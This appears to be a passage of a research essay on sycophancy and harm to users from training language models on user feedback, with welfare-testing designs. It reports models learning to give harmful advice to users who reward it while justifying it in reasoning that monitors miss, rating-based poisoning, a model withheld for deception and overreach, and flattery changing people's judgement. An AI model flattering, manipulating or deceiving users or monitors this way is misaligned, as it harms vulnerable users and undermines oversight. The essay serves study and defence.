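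Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Williams and colleagues asked trained models to write their reasoning before answering. The models occasionally described exploiting a vulnerable user, but much more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for that person. A monitor that looks only for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

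### How realistic are the experiments?

The most obvious objection is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models would be expensive and ethically difficult. They also argue that the simulation does not have to represent most users, because a small minority who reward harmful answers is enough to produce the result. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks with human annotators.

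This answers only part of the objection, because the simulated users rated every answer and the gameable ones consistently rewarded encouragement. Real users rarely give feedback, and the same person may welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next. Feedback this sparse and inconsistent would probably slow the learning without removing the incentive, but we can't estimate the slowdown from this study.

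Another objection is that the scenarios are extreme, because the booking tool always failed and risky actions led to good experiences. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and do not claim to know how common it would be in a real product.

Llama-3-8B is also a small model. The preprint reports the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not unique to Llama, but those models are also small and old by current standards. A more capable model may resist harmful requests better, but it may also be better at recognising which users will reward it for complying.

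### Later experiments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) extends the same settings by adding non-gameable users to more of them and varying the conditions more systematically. It concludes that safety training can either reduce or increase harmful misalignment, depending on how the environment is designed. Developers therefore cannot assume that more safety training makes a model safer to train on user feedback.

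Misalignment may arise even when no users want harmful answers. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment in which simulated users accept refusals and either praise ordinary qualities such as clarity or express harmless preferences about communication. If such feedback can cause misalignment, excluding gameable users from the training data would not fully prevent it.

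Some users may also mislead the model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies people who can only rate answers but use those ratings to insert false knowledge into the model, which reaches all users. Checking groups separately would not be enough to catch this, because every group could receive the same false claim.

### Evidence from real conversations

The best evidence that some real users reward potentially harmful answers comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, or writing all of a user's messages to a romantic partner.

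Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier response.

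This makes the central assumption of the simulations more plausible, but it doesn't show that training made Claude target anyone. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what happened after a conversation. Some users may also have good reasons for wanting to defer to the model. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

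### Checking each group separately

A developer usually doesn't know which users are gameable, but can still check whether the model treats people differently, for example by keeping the user's message the same and changing only the memory, as with the two restaurant owners. If the model warns an independent user and encourages a trusting one, the memory must be responsible. The matched pairs used to test reward models work the same way, except that they change the answer instead of the prompt.

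The memories in such a test should resemble those of real users, because the cue may be something nobody would think to try, such as a favourite colour. In replies to their post, the researchers suggest that developers could afford to test regularly with every user's memory. They expect this to catch only some harmful behaviour, since their filters also missed subtle cases.

Live conversations also need separate checks, for example by topic, signs of vulnerability and length of use. Random sampling is inefficient for small groups. If one in 300 conversations involves a severely vulnerable user, a developer would have to sample about 30,000 to find 100 such conversations. It takes less work to use an automated classifier to find likely cases and have people check some of them, along with a smaller random sample to estimate what the classifier misses.

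Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 groups and the usual 5% significance level, two or three will appear to have changed by chance. The developer can retest those groups on new conversations before deciding whether the change is real.

What the tests measure also matters, because a polite answer can still be manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether these change people's beliefs and behaviour. The tests involved participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. A developer could run tests like these before and after training on user feedback, and report the results for the worst-affected group as well as the average.

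## Testing whether users are better off

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on most tests before release. After release, it made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the tests failed to catch this.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

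The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings and new uses of memory. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one. One change adds predicted thumbs to the reward with a weight of 0.5, and they score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. The frank answer still leads by 0.05. A second change makes flattery more personal, which raises its advantage in thumbs to 0.7. The flattering answer now leads by 0.05, although the frank answer would still lead after either change alone. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the second change raises the best policy's share of flattering answers from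 38% to 62%.

OpenAI tested the model offline on personality and on skills such as maths and coding, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. But the reward used in training now included thumbs ratings too, so they were not an independent check.

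Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the results with users were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

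OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new models early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, among others, even when live tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

OpenAI has since withheld a model because of its behaviour. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The reasons given were high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. Neither case involved sycophancy, so it is still unclear whether sycophancy alone would stop a launch.

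OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to indefinitely halt a planned "adult mode" was more closely related to user welfare. The company wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and the effects of that flattery. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts: requests for advice, Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature. For the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also endorsed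 the user's action in an average of 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the descriptions of harmful acts.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps like these. The rate for ordinary advice counts only answers that explicitly took a position, which the typical model did for about 885 of the 3,027 questions.

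The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In another, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that took their side or one that disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on seven-point scales were with the sycophantic version.

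| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.61 |

A reward model trained on these quality ratings would learn to score replies higher when they take the user's side. The effect also showed in people's messages to the other person in the dispute, where 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

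People's judgements did not change significantly when the reply had a warm, human-like tone instead of a machine-like one, or when they were told that a person had written it. Removing gushing language may therefore leave most of the harm, because the harm comes from what the answer endorses.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Because the live conflicts were the participants' own, we can't tell how many participants owed anyone an apology. The results show that flattery changes people's judgement, but they don't show how often it leaves people worse off.

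### What people say they want and what they choose

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and they followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

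By the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person with the neutral version would be more satisfied than one with the sycophantic version about 56% of the time. People with the sycophantic version also came closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equal sources of advice.

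Several other expected effects did not appear. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. They also showed no significant difference in intellectual humility or in how they rated themselves against the average person. The result on social satisfaction needs repeating because the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

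Two of their other studies show how stated preferences and choices can differ. People said that emotional support in a conversation about a personal problem was much more important from someone close to them than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations). But when 500 people briefly tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

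### Liking less and wanting more

A short test can overestimate how much users will like a feature. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship.

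In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the colder ones. If the decline was steady, a one-week test would have measured an average lead of about 10 points. Meta's live tests last seven days, so they could miss most of a change like this. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

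By contrast, relationship-seeking versions increased attachment. They raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on average, and this effect grew over the month. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in the future by about 6 points. Both effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, which was also the most engaging. A developer who trains for engagement could therefore end up with the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

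The team found no benefit to emotional or social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on social health was also close to zero. The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month. However, people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

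Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it. About 23% fitted this pattern. It was more common with a relationship-seeking version than with a colder one, by one extra person in every 23, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test). Some people would also fit the pattern by chance, because both trends are estimated from a limited number of noisy ratings.

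### Comparing chatbot use with no chatbot

Heavy users of a chatbot are often lonelier, but that does not show that the chatbot made them lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. However, some people might have talked longer because they were having a bad month.

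Voice users seemed to do better than text users once the analysis controlled for time spent. But voice increased that time, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the most engaging voice, so controlling for it removes one of the ways voice could affect people. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every participant had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

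Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, provided a better comparison. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants with software. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person, while its working time did not change significantly. Some participants described asking friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered that survey.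 Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which could have influenced their answers.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot cannot reveal a harm that both versions cause equally. If both replace the same conversations with colleagues, users of each will be equally lonely and the test will show no difference. The harm can be detected only by comparing users with a group that uses the product less, or not at all.

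However, some evidence suggests that chatbots can benefit users, especially companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who weren't given one. But in another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

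The evidence is weaker over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users completed the second survey. The study also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to companions.

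### Designing a welfare test

A developer can combine these methods into a test that runs alongside the usual comparison of versions. The developer first randomly assigns users to the new or old version, and keeps a small share on the old one for several months. Without this comparison group, the developer could mistake the effects of ordinary use for those of the update. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for five days. How close they felt to the chatbot and how competent they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Comparing only the first and last days would have confused the two effects.

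Some measures need only short surveys. Users who agree to take part can rate an answer again a week later, when they know whether the advice worked or the code broke. They can also state a goal at the start, such as making up with a sister or finishing a job application, and report their progress after two weeks. A user who makes progress and no longer needs the chatbot counts as a success on this measure, whereas a retention measure would count that user as a loss.

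The developer can measure well-being more broadly with established questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues used short scales for loneliness, social connection, anxiety and depression, and general well-being. Asking the same people before and after helps, because adjusting for the first score roughly halves the number of people needed if the two scores have a correlation of 0.7.

Such a test still needs many answers. Without that adjustment, it needs about 1,600 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of this size from giving up AI almost entirely, so the difference between two versions of one chatbot is probably smaller. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 answers per version. If one user in ten replies, the developer has to invite about 390,000 people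 per version. A service with hundreds of millions of users can do this, but a small company probably can't and will have to rely more on later ratings, goals and published trials.

Missing replies can also make a new version look better when it isn't. Suppose 60% of users are glad a week later that they followed the advice, whichever version they had. With the old version, one in ten users replies, whether glad or disappointed. The new version drives away some of its disappointed users, so only one in twenty disappointed users replies, while glad users still reply at the old rate. The share of replies from glad users is then 60% for the old version and 75% for the new one. The developer can reduce this error by paying a small random sample of users to reply and by including people who have stopped using the product.

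The developer also needs results for separate groups, because harm to a few users barely changes the average. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across most personal traits, so age or personality may not be the best way to divide users. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, while daily time spent made no difference, which supports dividing users by how long they have been users. But even with 39,000 answers per version, a group making up 2% of users would provide only about 780, too few to detect an effect smaller than 0.14 standard deviations.

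Developers can also test for sycophancy before any user sees a new version. They can give it the kind of Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used and count how often it sides with someone most people judged to be in the wrong. A rise between versions is a reason to delay the live test, although this check can miss flattery that appears only with certain users.

### When the measures disagree

OpenAI had a conflict between its testers and its live results, and decided what to do about it after seeing both. It is safer to write the rule first, since good results make it tempting to explain away the bad ones. The rule might look like this:

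| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Immediate ratings rise but later ratings fall | Do not release, and reduce the weight of immediate ratings in the reward |
| Users approve but the model becomes more sycophantic | Hold the release until the cause is known |
| The average improves but one group gets worse | Retest that group, and hold the release if the harm appears again |
| Testers object but no measure changes | Build a test for what they describe before deciding |
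| Well-being shows no significant change | Release only if the interval excludes harm above a limit set in advance |

The last row matters because a small test will usually find no significant harm, even if there is some. Kirk and colleagues' interval of −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations would justify confidence that there is little or no harm, but an interval from −0.30 to +0.20 would be too wide.

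A strict rule will also block some harmless updates. If five independent measures can each block a release, and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about 23% of harmless updates will fail. As with tests of many groups, repeating the test on new users would remove most of these false alarms. But if there are signs of serious harm, the developer should stop the test before investigating.

### Should developers train for well-being?

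*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond testing and argues that every provider should offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose to turn it on, and could choose whether the model simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. The paper limits the proposal to personal matters such as relationships and hard decisions, and accepts immediate preference as a reasonable target for work such as coding.

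Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" may be fine once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A reward that scores each answer separately doesn't penalise that repetition.

Like retention, long-term outcomes such as regret are hard to attribute to any one answer. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways around this, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to reward features of single answers that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective, once research has confirmed the link. The second is to use a model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. The third is to collect delayed outcomes and train directly on comparisons between whole conversations.

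Critics can object that well-being is too hard to measure and too slow to observe, and that follow-up surveys could lead to intrusive data collection. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already train on engagement and similar measures, which also affect people's lives but get less scrutiny. They propose voluntary surveys that collect as little data as possible. Their reply is a good reason to measure welfare, but a weaker reason to include it in the reward. A policy trained to lower reported regret could learn to persuade people that they had chosen well, for example by flattering them. If developers instead use the survey as a test that can block a release, the policy has much less opportunity to exploit it.

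The objection about paternalism is harder to answer. A company that trains a model for users' own good has to decide what that good is, and reasonable people disagree about when to forgive a friend or leave a job. Many adults would resent a chatbot that challenges them when they want sympathy. Making the mode optional answers much of the objection, though Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

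But an optional mode may miss the people who need it most. After trying all three styles, most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic one, and the researchers conclude that offering a choice is unlikely to be enough. Participants chose after only three turns with each chatbot, and nobody had told them about possible effects on their relationships, so their choices are poor evidence of what well-informed people would choose. Still, the result suggests that few users would switch on a more challenging mode without a good reason.

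Asking users for their own judgement later is less paternalistic than applying the company's idea of a good life, because the users still decide what counts as success. But people don't always recognise flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and they might say the same a month later. Later ratings therefore need to be combined with facts that don't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, such as whether the user finished the application.

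Developers can also do a lot without imposing a view of well-being. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours what people like in the moment over what they think later, so it isn't neutral either. If developers stop rewarding a model for unearned agreement, users can still ask it for encouragement, and it can still comfort someone without endorsing their plans.

It is less clear that this requires new training. Anderson and colleagues argue that changes to the product or its instructions will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. But Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot from an ordinary GPT-4o by adding a step that removed validating language from each answer. OpenAI also reduced much of the harm from its April update with an emergency change to the system prompt, although it still had to restore the old model.
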